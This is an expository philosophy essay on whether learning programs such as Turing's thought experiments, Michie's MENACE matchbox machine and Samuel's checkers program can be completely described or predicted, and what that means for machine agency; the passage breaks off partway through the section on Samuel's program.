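# Can a Learning Program Be Completely Described? Game-Playing Programs, Prediction and Machine Agency

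## What it would mean to describe a learning program completely

A learning program changes its stored state in response to experience, and those changes affect its later behaviour. Game-playing programs are the classic examples. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s learned from experience until it could beat Samuel, and later programs have learned to beat the best human players of Go. Because such a program changes as it plays, an accurate description of it may become wrong even if nobody edits the code.

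Whether a learning program can be completely described is a practical problem for anyone who has to rely on it. The question also bears on an old philosophical dispute about agency, the capacity to act rather than merely be moved. According to one argument, machines lack agency because a program determines everything its machine does, so anyone who has the program can predict the machine's behaviour. The strength of this argument depends heavily on what "describe" and "predict" mean, and people use both words in several senses.

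### Two rules

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in its third position. Two tables describe this machine completely, at least if we ignore friction, wear and the moments when the wheel is between positions. The first has six entries, which give the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting. The second has three entries, which show whether the lamp is lit in each position.

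A learning program has the same form, with far larger tables. Call everything the program has stored at a given moment its state, and call whatever reaches it from outside its input: the position on the board, the opponent's move, the news that it has won or lost. Then two rules cover the program:

action = P(state, input)

new state = U(state, input)

P is the rule for choosing moves and U is the update rule. The program uses U to change its state in response to experience, then applies P to the new state to choose its next move.

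In a simple example, an opponent hides a coin in one hand, the program guesses which hand, and the opponent then shows the coin. The program stores a single number, n, which starts at 0. Under P, it guesses left if n is 0 or more and right otherwise. Under U, it adds 1 to n if the coin was on the left and subtracts 1 if it was on the right. Suppose the coin is on the right for two rounds and then on the left for two. The program guesses left in the first round and loses, and n falls to −1. It guesses right in the second round, and n falls to −2. It guesses right again in the third and fourth rounds, while n climbs back to 0, so in the fifth round it guesses left. If an observer had concluded after the second round that the program always guesses right rather than left from then on, that description would have held for two more rounds and failed in the fifth.

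U stayed the same throughout, and so did P as a rule about both state and input. The policy in force changed. It is P with the current value of n filled in, so it is "guess left" when n is 0 and "guess right" when n is −1. This is normally what people mean when they say a program has changed its strategy.

(By the broad definition given at the start, even the wheel might pass for a learner, since its position depends on what the lever did earlier. Ordinary usage asks for more. Turing sketched a machine in which a reward makes the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment makes them less likely. An update rule of that sort pushes the state towards better results, and the wheel has nothing like it.)

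The two-rule form can also describe programs that rewrite their own update rule. In a lecture of February 1947, quoted in Tech Monitor's *Tech Time Machine*, Turing imagined a machine whose instruction tables could modify those same tables until they had "altered out of all recognition". A digital computer keeps its instructions in its store along with everything else, so the rewritten instructions count as part of the state, and the fixed rule is the one by which the hardware executes whatever instructions are in the store. U then amounts to little more than "do what the store specifies", and a reader who wants to know how the program learns has to look in the state.

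Turing thought it probably wise to include a random element in a learning machine. In that case, P and U each take a third argument, the random number drawn at that step. The two rules then give only probabilities, unless we have a record of the draws and can treat them as further inputs.

### Five things called a description

A description of the coin program might mean its code, which is the two short rules above. The code alone does not determine what the program will guess next, because the guess also depends on n.

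Or they might want the present state, which is one number. No one can interpret −1 without the code, or recover the past from it, since n is −1 after a single "right", after "left, right, right", and after infinitely many other sequences. A real machine's state is much larger, but one can still write it down. Turing put the storage of the Manchester computer of 1950 at about 165,000 binary digits, which allows roughly 10^50,000 different states. Specifying which of these the machine is in takes about 50,000 decimal digits, or some 33 sheets of paper at Turing's rate of 50 lines to the sheet and 30 digits to the line.

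A third kind of description is a replay, which reproduces a past run exactly. It requires the code, the starting state, the recorded inputs in order and any random numbers the program used. For the coin program, the recorded inputs are a sequence of lefts and rights. A replay is useful for investigating what went wrong, but it covers only one run. It does not show what the program would have done if the opponent had played differently, or which opponent it will face next.

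A forecast states in advance what the program will do. Turing observed that it seems always possible to predict all of a machine's future states from its initial state and input signals. He compared this with the French mathematician Laplace's view that a complete account of the universe at one moment would allow someone to predict its future. He thought prediction was much closer to being practical for machines, because a tiny error about the present state of the universe can grow into an enormous one, whereas a machine that jumps between a few sharply distinct states does not magnify small physical disturbances.

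That is right about physical disturbances, but it does not protect against a mistake about which state the machine is in. If n is 0 and we take it to be −1, the smallest possible mistake, we will predict the opposite of the machine's next guess.

The phrase "and its input signals" raises the larger difficulty. A game-playing program's inputs come from an opponent who reacts to its moves, so forecasting the game requires forecasting the opponent too. The calculation must also finish before the move arrives. Turing noted that a digital computer can mimic any other if it has enough storage and speed, but a computer that lacks either might not produce the forecast in time.

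Predicting a program does not always require its code, however. A person who has watched the coin program guess right for fifty rounds, against an opponent who favours the right hand, will predict its next guess quite well without reading its code. Turing gave an example where observation seems to help much less. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not yet tried. At two seconds a question, trying every sixteen-figure number would take more than 600 million years. In a thousand years, which Turing offered as a reasonable time for the job, a tester would get through about one in 600,000. His challenge does not prove that prediction was impossible, and a clever codebreaker might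 have found a pattern. Still, it shows that a program's length has little to do with how easily an outsider can predict it.

Last, an explanation is an account of why the program plays as it does, short enough for a person to follow and use. The coin program can be explained by saying that it guesses whichever hand the coin has favoured so far, and left if there is a tie. That explanation leaves nothing out, which is unlikely to be possible for larger programs. Turing wanted to allow for engineers who build a machine that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because their method was largely experimental. Such engineers could hand over the code and every digit of the state and still be unable to explain the machine. An explanation may also be true and useful without being enough to predict the next move, such as "it likes to trade pieces when it is ahead" for a chess program.

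### Conditional description

A conditional description falls between the program's code and a forecast of its behavior. It specifies what the program will do for each possible input, but not which inputs it will receive. Similarly, a price list shows what every item costs without predicting what the next customer will buy.

The code and the present state together give a conditional description of any program that uses no chance. For each possible sequence of inputs, one can run the two rules and read off the actions. This description is compact, but using it takes computation. One could also do all the computation beforehand and write the results in a table. Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper discusses such a machine, which Claude Shannon and John McCarthy proposed in 1956. Their machine holds a "dictionary" with a response to every possible input situation, including past history,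 and only looks up entries. They meant it as an objection to Turing's test of machine thinking, since it could carry on a conversation without doing anything they would call thought. Copeland answers that the table would be finite but astronomically large, so the machine is possible only in a world very unlike this one.

A dictionary for the coin program needs one entry for every possible history of the coin. There are about a million histories after 20 rounds and about 10^30 after 100, which is too many to write out. The dictionary and the two-line code have the same content, so it seems fair to call either one complete. Neither forecasts the program's behaviour until someone adds the inputs, and the dictionary would be useless as an explanation even though it leaves out nothing about the behaviour.

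Learning does not by itself prevent a complete conditional description. Each entry in the dictionary takes the past into account, so the entries already cover every change the program could undergo.

### The predictability objection

The argument against machine agency can now have a definite form. Call it the predictability objection.

1. If someone can fully describe a thing, and predict its behaviour, from its program, then that thing is not an agent.
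2. Every computer program allows this, at least in principle.
3. So no computer program is an agent.

The usual source for it is a remark that Ada Lovelace published in 1843. Lovelace had translated a memoir on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added long notes. In Note G, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the Engine's powers. She denied that it could claim to originate anything, and added, "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

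Lovelace's remark differs considerably from the numbered argument. She was writing about one machine and mentioned neither agency nor prediction. Later writers often put the remark as the claim that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, but Turing pointed out in a footnote that the word "only" is not in Lovelace's sentence. The physicist Douglas Hartree helped bring the remark into modern debate. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* examines the disputes of 1946 to 1951, in which Hartree drew on Lovelace's notes to play down Turing's claims for the intellectual potential of computers. Yet Hartree also wrote, in a passage that Turing quoted with approval, that Lovelace's remark does not rule out building equipment that could learn. Turing went further, arguing that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine and so, with enough storage and speed, could have mimicked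 any learning machine that anyone might build.

The step from "originates nothing" to "is not an agent" depends on a claim about freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry finds a deeper misgiving about autonomy in Lovelace's remark, which is that computers are deterministic systems and so can never have the free will that people are aware of in themselves. On this view, predictability is the outward sign of determinism. If the program determines every action, then a person who has the program can work out the actions beforehand, and the machine seems to contribute nothing.

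The argument is valid if "describe" and "predict" keep the same meanings from the first premise to the second. I suspect they don't, but this is easy to check.

If "describe" means conditional description, the second premise is true of any program whose code and state someone has, with probabilities in place of certainties where the program uses chance. If "predict" means forecast, the premise holds only for someone who also has the program's future inputs and enough time to do the calculation. If the objection needs an explanation that a person can follow, the premise is false of many programs. The first premise must then use whichever meaning makes the second one true, and it is not obvious that a conditional description, which leaves the program's future inputs open, is enough to rule out agency. Philosophers have also attacked the first premise on other grounds.

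Pointing to a random element is not an easy way to defend machine agency. Turing noted that people sometimes say a machine with a random element has free will, but he would not use the phrase himself. An observer normally cannot tell whether a machine has such an element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of π behaves in much the same way.

### Surprise, and the rules that change

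Turing replied to Lovelace's remark in two places, and one reply is stronger than the other. He first considered a variant of it, that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this happened because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated hastily and carelessly. He thought the opposing view wrongly assumed that a mind that grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. Someone can know the rules of chess, for example, without knowing whether White can force a win.

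Turing's surprise at what machines do only partly answers the predictability objection. It shows that someone can have a program without having a forecast of what it will do. But Turing would have been less surprised if he had been more careful, and a defender of the second premise can insist that "in principle" was there to cover such lapses. Turing expected critics to complain that his surprise came from some creative act of his own and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act when the source is a person or a book.

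In *Can computers surprise us?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2021), Sylvie Delacroix calls Turing's translation of "originate" into "surprise" peculiar. Delacroix gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts, none of whom had anticipated its value, even though the rules already allowed it. On this account, originating something requires the ability to interpret shared expectations and challenge them while remaining intelligible, which Delacroix thinks today's learning machines arguably lack. One can dispute that standard, but unpredictability is still not enough, since a roulette wheel is unpredictable and originates nothing. Evidence that a program is hard to predict therefore counts against the second premise of the objection, but does not by itself show that the program originates anything.

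Turing's second reply concerns how a machine can learn if its rules never change. The rules ought to describe completely how the machine will react, whatever its history and whatever changes it undergoes, so they must stay constant. Turing accepted this, but wrote that the rules that change in learning are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States without explaining the comparison. Presumably he meant that Congress can pass and repeal ordinary laws while the Constitution, which sets out how to do so, stays in place.

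In the coin program, "guess right" is an ordinary law. It held for three rounds and then lapsed. The instruction to add or subtract 1 belongs to the constitution, together with the rule that turns n into a guess. The puzzle arises only for someone who uses the single word "rules" for both. (The comparison is loose at one point, since Americans can amend their Constitution. The nearest equivalent would be a program that rewrites its own update rule, and there the fixed rule is the hardware's.)

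This answer concedes more to the predictability objection than one might expect, because it accepts that every learning machine has a complete and unchanging set of rules. But Turing denied that the people around the machine would understand much of what those rules had produced. A learning machine's teacher, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict the pupil's behaviour. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he said the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, and gets it only with a struggle. He expected the teacher's ignorance to be greatest in the later education of a machine that had grown from a well-tried design. A teacher at that stage may have the code, and can make rough predictions from long experience with the machine, but cannot explain its behaviour or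 picture its current state.

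## MENACE: a learning machine made of matchboxes

Turing expected teachers to know little about what was going on inside a learning machine. Donald Michie, a biologist at the University of Edinburgh, soon built one whose teacher could know everything about it. MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, dates from about 1961 and plays the game Americans call tic-tac-toe. It has no electronics and stores what it has learned as coloured beads, which anyone can tip out and count. If a complete description of any learner is possible, it should be possible for MENACE, and philosophers have used the machine to argue about whether such a description would rule out agency.

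### Boxes and beads

MENACE always moves first, and it has a matchbox for each position in which it has to choose a move. Michie (1963), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, put the number of boxes at 287. Gardner (1991), in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine*, wrote of three hundred, while *MENACE* (2015) and Chalkdust's *Menace* both give 304. If rotations and reflections count as the same position, there are 1, 12, 108 and 183 unfinished positions before the machine's first, second, third and fourth moves, a total of 304. The fifth move needs no box because only one square is left. Michie did not explain how he got 287.

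Symmetry also cuts the number of moves. An empty board has nine squares but only three different openings: a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. The opening box therefore starts with four white beads for the corner, four lilac for the side and four gold for the centre.

To get a move from MENACE, an operator finds the box with the current position drawn on it, shakes it and tilts it forwards. The beads run down to a V-shaped partition, and the colour of the first to arrive determines the move. After the game, the operator adjusts the three or four boxes used. If MENACE lost, the operator removes the bead that determined the move from each box. If it drew, the operator puts each bead back with one more of the same colour, and if it won, the operator adds three more instead of one.

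Suppose MENACE opens in the corner, which at the start has a probability of 4/12. The opening box then changes as follows.

| Result of the corner opening | White | Lilac | Gold | Chance of opening in the corner next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4/12, or 33% |
| One loss | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3/11, or 27% |
| One win | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7/15, or 47% |
| One loss and one win | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6/14, or 43% |

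A loss with white also raises the chances of lilac and gold from 4/12 to 4/11 each, although MENACE has tried neither. The number of white beads is 4 + 3w + d − l, where w, d and l are the numbers of games MENACE has won, drawn and lost after opening in the corner. Six white beads could come from a win and a loss in either order, or from two draws, so, as with the coin program, the history cannot be worked out from the count.

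Michie wanted results to affect late moves more than early ones, since a recent choice is more likely to be responsible for the outcome. So he put fewer beads in the later boxes: three of each colour for the second move, two for the third and one for the fourth. In a fourth-move box with three colours, each move starts with a probability of 1/3. One defeat removes the only bead for the move played, and MENACE will never make that move from that position again. One win raises the move's probability to 4/6. Even an early box can run out of beads after enough defeats, and according to *MENACE*, the machine then resigns.

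Michie plotted the machine's first tournament against a human opponent as a line of dots that dropped one level for each defeat and rose one for each draw and three for each win. The slope showed how well MENACE was playing. Because every game used the opening box, the line's height also showed how many beads that box had gained since the start.

With help from D. J. M. Martin of the computer company Ferranti, he also simulated the machine on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played both sides at about a game a second. The program stored odds instead of beads and adjusted them after each game. A win multiplied the odds on a move by some number, and a defeat divided them by the same number. With a multiplier of 2, for example, a win turned odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, raising the move's probability from 2/5 to 4/7.

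When the opening player learned against an opponent that moved at random, neither of two runs produced infallible play. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were almost certainly too strong, so that the program formed preferences from too little evidence and never entirely lost them. When both sides learned, however, they were playing at a near-expert level after a few hundred games.

### The state on a page

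A list of bead counts, in a fixed order, describes the state of MENACE between games. Even if we use the larger number of boxes and ignore symmetry within each box, there are at most 1,182 counts: nine for the opening, seven for each second-move box, five for each third-move box and three for each fourth-move box. Every count starts as a single digit, so the initial state fits on Turing's sheet of paper, which has room for 1,500 digits. A long tournament would raise some counts to two digits, and the list might then need a second page. During a game, we would also have to record the board position and the beads drawn so far.

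The operator's instructions would fill another paragraph or two. In the notation used for the coin program, P is "find the box for this position and draw a bead" and U is "add or remove beads according to the result". Together, the instructions and the page of counts describe everything that affects how MENACE plays, except the shaking of the boxes.

They yield probabilities. A new machine chooses each opening with probability 4/12, so a forecast of any one of them will be right about one time in three. The probabilities cover learning as well. If MENACE would lose after opening in the corner, the probability that it opens there in both of its first two games is 4/12 × 3/11, or 1/11. If it would win, the probability is 4/12 × 7/15, or about 16%. Given a full description of the opponent, we could calculate the probability of any possible tournament in this way, including every change it would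 make to the beads. These probabilities are therefore a complete description, conditional on the opponent.

To get the actual moves, we also need the draws. In the matchbox machine, each bead stands for a move, so a record of the draws is also a record of the moves. With that record, we can replay a past tournament and recover every bead count along the way. A computer version could calculate its "random" numbers from a stored starting value, as many programs do. That value would then be part of the state, and the state would determine the move.

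A program that changes with experience can become easier to predict, as MENACE often does. If the opening box came to hold 40 gold beads, which stand for the centre, and only two each of white and lilac, anyone who predicted the centre would be right ten times in eleven on average. When a late box has only one colour left, its move is certain.

MENACE also has a good short explanation: it tends to repeat moves that came before wins and draws and to drop those that came before losses. Explaining a particular preference is harder. If the opening box is full of gold beads, we know that the centre has done well, but we cannot tell from the beads whether the centre is a strong opening or the opponent kept making the same mistake.

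### Three observers

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) used MENACE to argue that whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer takes into account. A car's owner, for instance, may be interested in its anti-theft device and where it is parked overnight, while a mechanic attends to the engine and the paintwork, so they form different models of the same car.

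They proposed three criteria for an agent, all relative to a level of abstraction. An agent is interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus. And it is adaptable, meaning it can change the "transition rules" by which its state changes.

Someone who watches MENACE play a single game sees the board after each turn and the final result. MENACE responds to the opponent's moves, so it is interactive. Its choices do not seem to follow from anything on the board, and Floridi and Sanders counted it as autonomous. But the observer sees no sign in one game that MENACE ever changes how it chooses moves, so at this level it is not adaptable and is not an agent.

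A spectator who watches a whole tournament sees MENACE's results improve. Standard statistical methods will show that it no longer chooses its moves as it did at the start. It now meets all three criteria for agency.

An observer who can also see the boxes and the operator's manual finds a fixed procedure. What looked like a changing rule is a routine update of the contents of some matchboxes. Floridi and Sanders concluded that at this level MENACE is still interactive and autonomous but is no longer adaptable, and so ceases to be an agent. (They also wrote that after enough games MENACE becomes unable to make a losing move, which is more than Michie's simulated runs support.)

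Users of commercial software usually cannot read its code, so Floridi and Sanders thought such software should be discussed at a level where the code is invisible. At that level, programs that learn are agents. Floridi and Sanders could then treat these programs as sources of good and evil, and hold them accountable in that limited sense, without supposing that the programs have minds or deserve blame.

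Prediction plays no part in the case of the opened boxes, so the case does not support the predictability objection, even though a full description appears to take away MENACE's agency. Someone who can see every bead in the first-move box of a new MENACE can predict the first move no better than someone who has never looked inside, because the three colours are equally likely. Unlike the spectator, however, the observer of the boxes can state a single rule that covers all the games.

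### Does opening the boxes remove the adaptation?

The conclusion follows from a strict reading of the definition of adaptability. Once the bead counts are part of the state, P and U stay the same from the first game to the last, so nothing changes the transition rules. In Turing's comparison, the changes a spectator notices are like new ordinary laws, and the fixed rules that someone can read in the manual are like the constitution.

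But the ordinary laws did change. After a win with white, the chance of a corner opening rises from 33% to 47%, whether or not anyone looks in the box. Someone who looks will know this after one game, while a spectator would have to watch many games to detect it. The person with the manual also sees everything the spectator sees, and it would be strange if the extra information made the improvement disappear. It seems better to say that opening the boxes explains the adaptation. The philosopher Christian List similarly holds that a low-level description of a system leaves its agency intact.

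Floridi and Sanders noted that if something stores its transition rules in its internal state, where the observer can see them, then adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. MENACE's beads seem to be such a case, since anyone who opens the boxes can see them and they determine the chance of every move.

We can also imagine a spectator who has read the manual and knows how many beads each box started with, but never looks inside one. This person can work out every bead count from the moves and results of each game, and so knows as much about the beads as someone who looks into the boxes. MENACE would presumably still be adaptable at this person's level, because the beads are not among the features observed. It is hard to see why the machine's agency should depend on whether an observer counts the beads or calculates their number.

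Floridi and Sanders could reply that they never meant the result to be a fact about the machine alone. In their view, nothing is an agent apart from a level of abstraction, and "adaptable" is a technical term for how something appears at a level. This reply is consistent, but it makes the result much less useful to anyone who wants to deny agency to machines. They mentioned the view, which they associated with followers of Thomas Hobbes, that science could eventually model a human being as an automaton with definite states and transition rules. If that view is right, a human being would also fail the test of adaptability at a low enough level.

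In the first version of Michie's simulation, a win always raised the odds on a move and a defeat always lowered them. Michie later changed the program to compare each result with a running average of earlier ones, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a defeat as −1. A draw then raised the odds on a move if the program had been doing badly and lowered them if it had been doing well. For example, if the multiplier for a move is 2, a draw multiplies the odds by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, when the average is −0.5, and by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71, when the average is +0.5.

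A spectator who had worked out how the program responds to draws might eventually conclude that it had changed its way of learning, but anyone with the code would see a fixed formula with one more stored number. Experience could also adjust how quickly old games lose weight in the average, but a full description would then include a fixed rule for that adjustment. If adaptability requires the rules to change even under a complete description, no program can be adaptive, however much it learns, so this requirement can't distinguish MENACE from any other program.

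Other definitions of learning avoid this problem. In a sequel with the same title as the 1963 paper, Michie (1982) defined machine learning as a program modifying or creating stored information structures so that the information it delivers becomes more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster. By this definition, if we open MENACE's boxes and find that the bead counts have changed for the better, we have direct evidence that it has learned.

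### Tables and their designers

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, also used levels of abstraction, but to argue against the idea that such programs are moral agents. They compared the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's, and distinguished agents controlled by unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables. They argued that when we take the designer's view, an unmodifiable table sets an artificial agent apart from a human one. They held that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They added that the designer would retain strong moral responsibility even for an agent that had a fully modifiable table, could learn and had something like intentions.

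MENACE can be described by either of two tables. One has a row for each position, showing the current chance of each move, and the operator changes it after every game. The other is much larger, with a row for every combination of position and bead counts, and never needs changing. The distinction is clearer if we ask which parts of the machine experience can alter, given how its designer built it. In MENACE, experience can alter the number of beads but not the three-bead bonus for a win.

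A program that can rewrite its own update rule comes closer to having a fully modifiable table, since only the hardware's rules stay fixed. Its designer has decided less about how it will learn than MENACE's designer did. But this is a difference of degree, and I doubt that it marks the point at which something becomes an agent.

The claim about responsibility is better supported, and it does not depend on how we draw the tables. Michie decided how many beads to put in each box and how much to reward a win. When the simulated player settled on moves too quickly, he identified the strength of the rewards and punishments, which he had set, as the likely cause.

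Matthias took the opposite view, arguing that the makers and operators of learning machines can no longer predict, even in principle, what their machines will do, so we cannot hold them morally responsible for it. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". MENACE is a counterexample to the general claim if "predict" covers probabilities, since Michie could in principle have calculated the chance of every move. If "predict" means forecasting each move, the claim is true of MENACE, but it is also true of a roulette wheel, and we don't usually excuse a casino for what its wheels do. The argument is more plausible for machines whose makers cannot calculate even the range of likely behaviour.

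Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller later added a third point of view, that of society as a whole, because artificial agents affect people other than their users. Demir (2012), in the preface to *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, reports that they thought the method of levels could handle new kinds of computing such as cloud and quantum computing. So they objected only to a particular use of the method.

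### Disputes about the criteria

In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, Lucas (2012) went further, criticising all three criteria, finding Floridi and Sanders's examples particularly problematic, and denying that any level of abstraction is natural. According to Demir, Floridi replied that the criticism rested on serious misunderstandings and was beyond repair.

MENACE raises a problem for the autonomy criterion. It is supposed to be autonomous at every level, yet matchboxes do nothing by themselves. The operator has to find the right box, shake it, place the piece on the board and change the beads afterwards. MENACE appears to act without outside help only if we ignore the operator or count the operator as part of the machine. Counting the operator as part of the machine is reasonable, since the operator only follows the manual and the Pegasus computer later did the same work without an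 operator. But the verdict of autonomy then depends on where we draw the boundary of the system as well as on which features we observe.

Floridi and Sanders held that, even if no level is natural, we can compare levels and rank them by how informative and coherent they are, how well they fit the data and how much they explain. They therefore rejected the sort of relativism that would make MENACE an agent for anyone who looks at it in the right way. Floridi later defended a refined version of the method against critics of levels in philosophy, in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*. For MENACE, Floridi and Sanders's criteria seem to favour the level of the observer with the manual, who can explain the spectator's statistics and much else. But they said that MENACE is not an agent at that level. We would need some other reason to prefer the tournament level, such as the interests of an opponent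 who only wants to know whether the same trick will work twice.

Many philosophers would say that the three criteria leave out what matters most. In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, van Lier (2023) lists capacities that philosophers have linked to agency, including setting goals, reasoning about what to do and being able to settle what happens. Less demanding criteria became attractive to people who wanted to count animals, organisations and robots as agents too. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier argues for a narrower notion, on which things can be "up to" an agent. A corner opening does not seem to be up to MENACE, because it depends on which bead happens to reach the partition first.

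The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* starts from an even looser definition. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counted as an agent anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. They did not require it to adapt, so a matchbox player with suitable sensors and arms would qualify before it had learned anything, and would still qualify after someone had learned how it worked.

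*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) instead defines an agent by its internal architecture. By that definition, we would have to look inside MENACE to find out whether it is an agent, and a complete description of its mechanism would be the main evidence either way.

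## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Wiener

Noughts and crosses is small enough for MENACE to have a matchbox for every position in which it must choose a move, but checkers is too large for that. Arthur Samuel of IBM estimated that following every path through the game would involve about 10^40 choices of moves, which would take 10^21 centuries for a machine that considered three every billionth of a second. (Researchers did not establish until 2007 that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.) A checkers program therefore has to evaluate positions it has not encountered before. Samuel's program did this with a formula, which it revised as it played.

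In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a computer could learn to beat its programmer at the game after 8 or 10 hours of play. The following year, his program became the main example in a public argument about whether learning machines escape their makers' control.

### Looking ahead and keeping score

To choose a move, the program lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It usually looks at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and goes further where a capture is pending, up to 20 moves. It then scores the positions at the ends of these sequences and works backwards, assuming that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program.

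Suppose the program can choose between two moves. After the first, the opponent can reach positions that score +9 or −4. After the second, the opponent can reach +2 or +3. The first move is worth −4 and the second +2, so the program plays the second, even though the first could lead to +9.

The score is a weighted sum. Each term measures the difference between the two sides on some feature of the board, such as how many squares a side can move to, and a coefficient sets how much that feature counts. The piece-advantage term always counts having more pieces than the opponent as good, with kings and ordinary pieces weighted three to two, and Samuel did not let the program's learning change this. He wrote that if he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, and learning could only have made it better at giving pieces away. He regarded the sign as, in effect,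 one of the instructions that defined the program's task.

### Learning by rote and learning by generalisation

Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program saved positions it had encountered, along with the scores it had computed for them. If it searched three moves ahead and reached a saved position whose score was already based on a three-move search, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. To clear out positions the program rarely used, Samuel gave each one an age that rose at intervals and halved whenever the program used the position. The program deleted any position that grew too old.

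After many games, the program had stored about 53,000 positions. It played openings very well and avoided most of the obvious traps in endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and thought it would need at least 20 times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

In learning by generalisation, the program saves lessons instead of positions. Samuel had it act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revises its formula as it plays, while Beta keeps the same one for the whole game. If Alpha wins, or is ahead when the game stops, Beta takes over Alpha's formula. If Beta wins, Alpha gets a black mark. After three black marks, the program sets the largest coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero, a crude change meant to get Alpha unstuck.

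Alpha learns during a game, before the result is known. At each turn, it compares the score it gave the position at its previous turn with the score it now gets by looking ahead from the current one. Samuel called the difference delta. If the old score was 10 and the new one is 16, delta is +6, and the old score was probably too low. The terms that raised the old score should then get more weight, and those that lowered it should get less.

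The program makes these changes indirectly, by keeping a correlation for each term. This is a number between −1 and 1 that reflects how regularly the sign of the term's contribution has matched the sign of delta. The correlations determine the coefficients. If a term's correlation is negative, the program reverses the term's sign, so a feature it had counted as good now counts as bad.

Improving a formula by making its scores match its own later scores is somewhat circular. Samuel pointed out that a formula could get a perfect match by counting the squares on the board, since that number never changes. The fixed piece-advantage term prevents this by tying the scores to something that matters in the game.

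### Replacing the terms

Samuel let the program change the features in Alpha's formula as well as their coefficients. He supplied 38 terms besides piece advantage. At any time, 16 of them were in the formula and the other 22 were kept in a queue.

After each move, the program put a mark against the term in the formula with the lowest correlation. When a term had eight marks, it went to the back of the queue, and the term at the front took its place, starting with a correlation of zero. On average the program replaced one term every eight moves, so a discarded term returned to the formula after about 176 moves. There are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms from 38, not counting the choice of coefficients.

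Samuel would have preferred a program that invented its own terms, but he had found no satisfactory way to make one. He also thought that nobody knew enough about checkers to draw up a proper list. So he supplied many overlapping terms, hoping to cover everything that mattered. Some were loosely based on expert play, and he had discovered others more or less by accident. Twenty-seven were simple. Each of the rest combined two simple features and had a value of 1 if, say, a side was ahead on one and behind on the other, and 0 otherwise.

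In the first series of tests, Alpha began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally, and played 28 games against Beta. The program discarded 29 different terms, most of them twice. At least 20 terms held the largest coefficient at some point, and two of these later held it again with their signs reversed.

| Games | Changes of leading term | Terms involved | Alpha's results | Samuel's account of the play |
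|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | at least 14 | 10 | 3 won, 4 lost | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | at least 8 | 5 | 6 won, 1 lost | steadily better, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 8 | 5 | 5 won, 2 lost | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | at least 4 | 3 | 2 won, 5 lost | approaching better than average |

By the last seven games, Alpha's opponent was using formulas that Alpha had developed, so Alpha's poor results in those games do not show that it was getting worse. Still, Samuel called the learning erratic and "none too stable". Bad play by the opponent often misled the program, and new terms tended to take over the formula on too little evidence. Among other changes, Samuel had the program bring in a new term only every 32 moves and required Alpha to have a majority of wins before Beta would adopt its formula.

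In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, drew six and lost four. Samuel warned against a strict comparison with the first series, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's formula during some of the games. The formula did settle down, however. After 42 games and 1,039 sets of adjustments, the term with the largest coefficient combined mobility with control of the centre, both of which the program had by then discarded as separate terms.

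### The same games in a different order

In MENACE's opening box, a win followed by a loss leaves the same beads as a loss followed by a win. In Samuel's program the order of games can matter, and a simplified version shows why. Its formula has room for two terms and begins with mobility and the back row, with the centre in reserve. Every coefficient starts at 0. Each game is one of two kinds. A game of kind P gives evidence for mobility and the centre, and a game of kind Q gives evidence for the back row and the centre. Evidence for a term adds one point to its coefficient, but only if the term is in the formula at the time. After every second game, unless the two terms are level, the program replaces the weaker one with the term in reserve, which enters at 0.

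Now let the program learn from two games of each kind.

| Order of games | Coefficients after two games | Replacement | Formula after four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, Q, Q | mobility 2, back row 0 | centre for back row | 2 × mobility + 2 × centre |
| Q, Q, P, P | mobility 0, back row 2 | centre for mobility | 2 × back row + 2 × centre |
| P, Q, P, Q | mobility 1, back row 1 | none | 2 × mobility + 2 × back row |

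The same four games produce three different formulas. All four gave evidence for the centre, but in the last case the centre never enters the formula because the program was not keeping a record for it when the evidence came.

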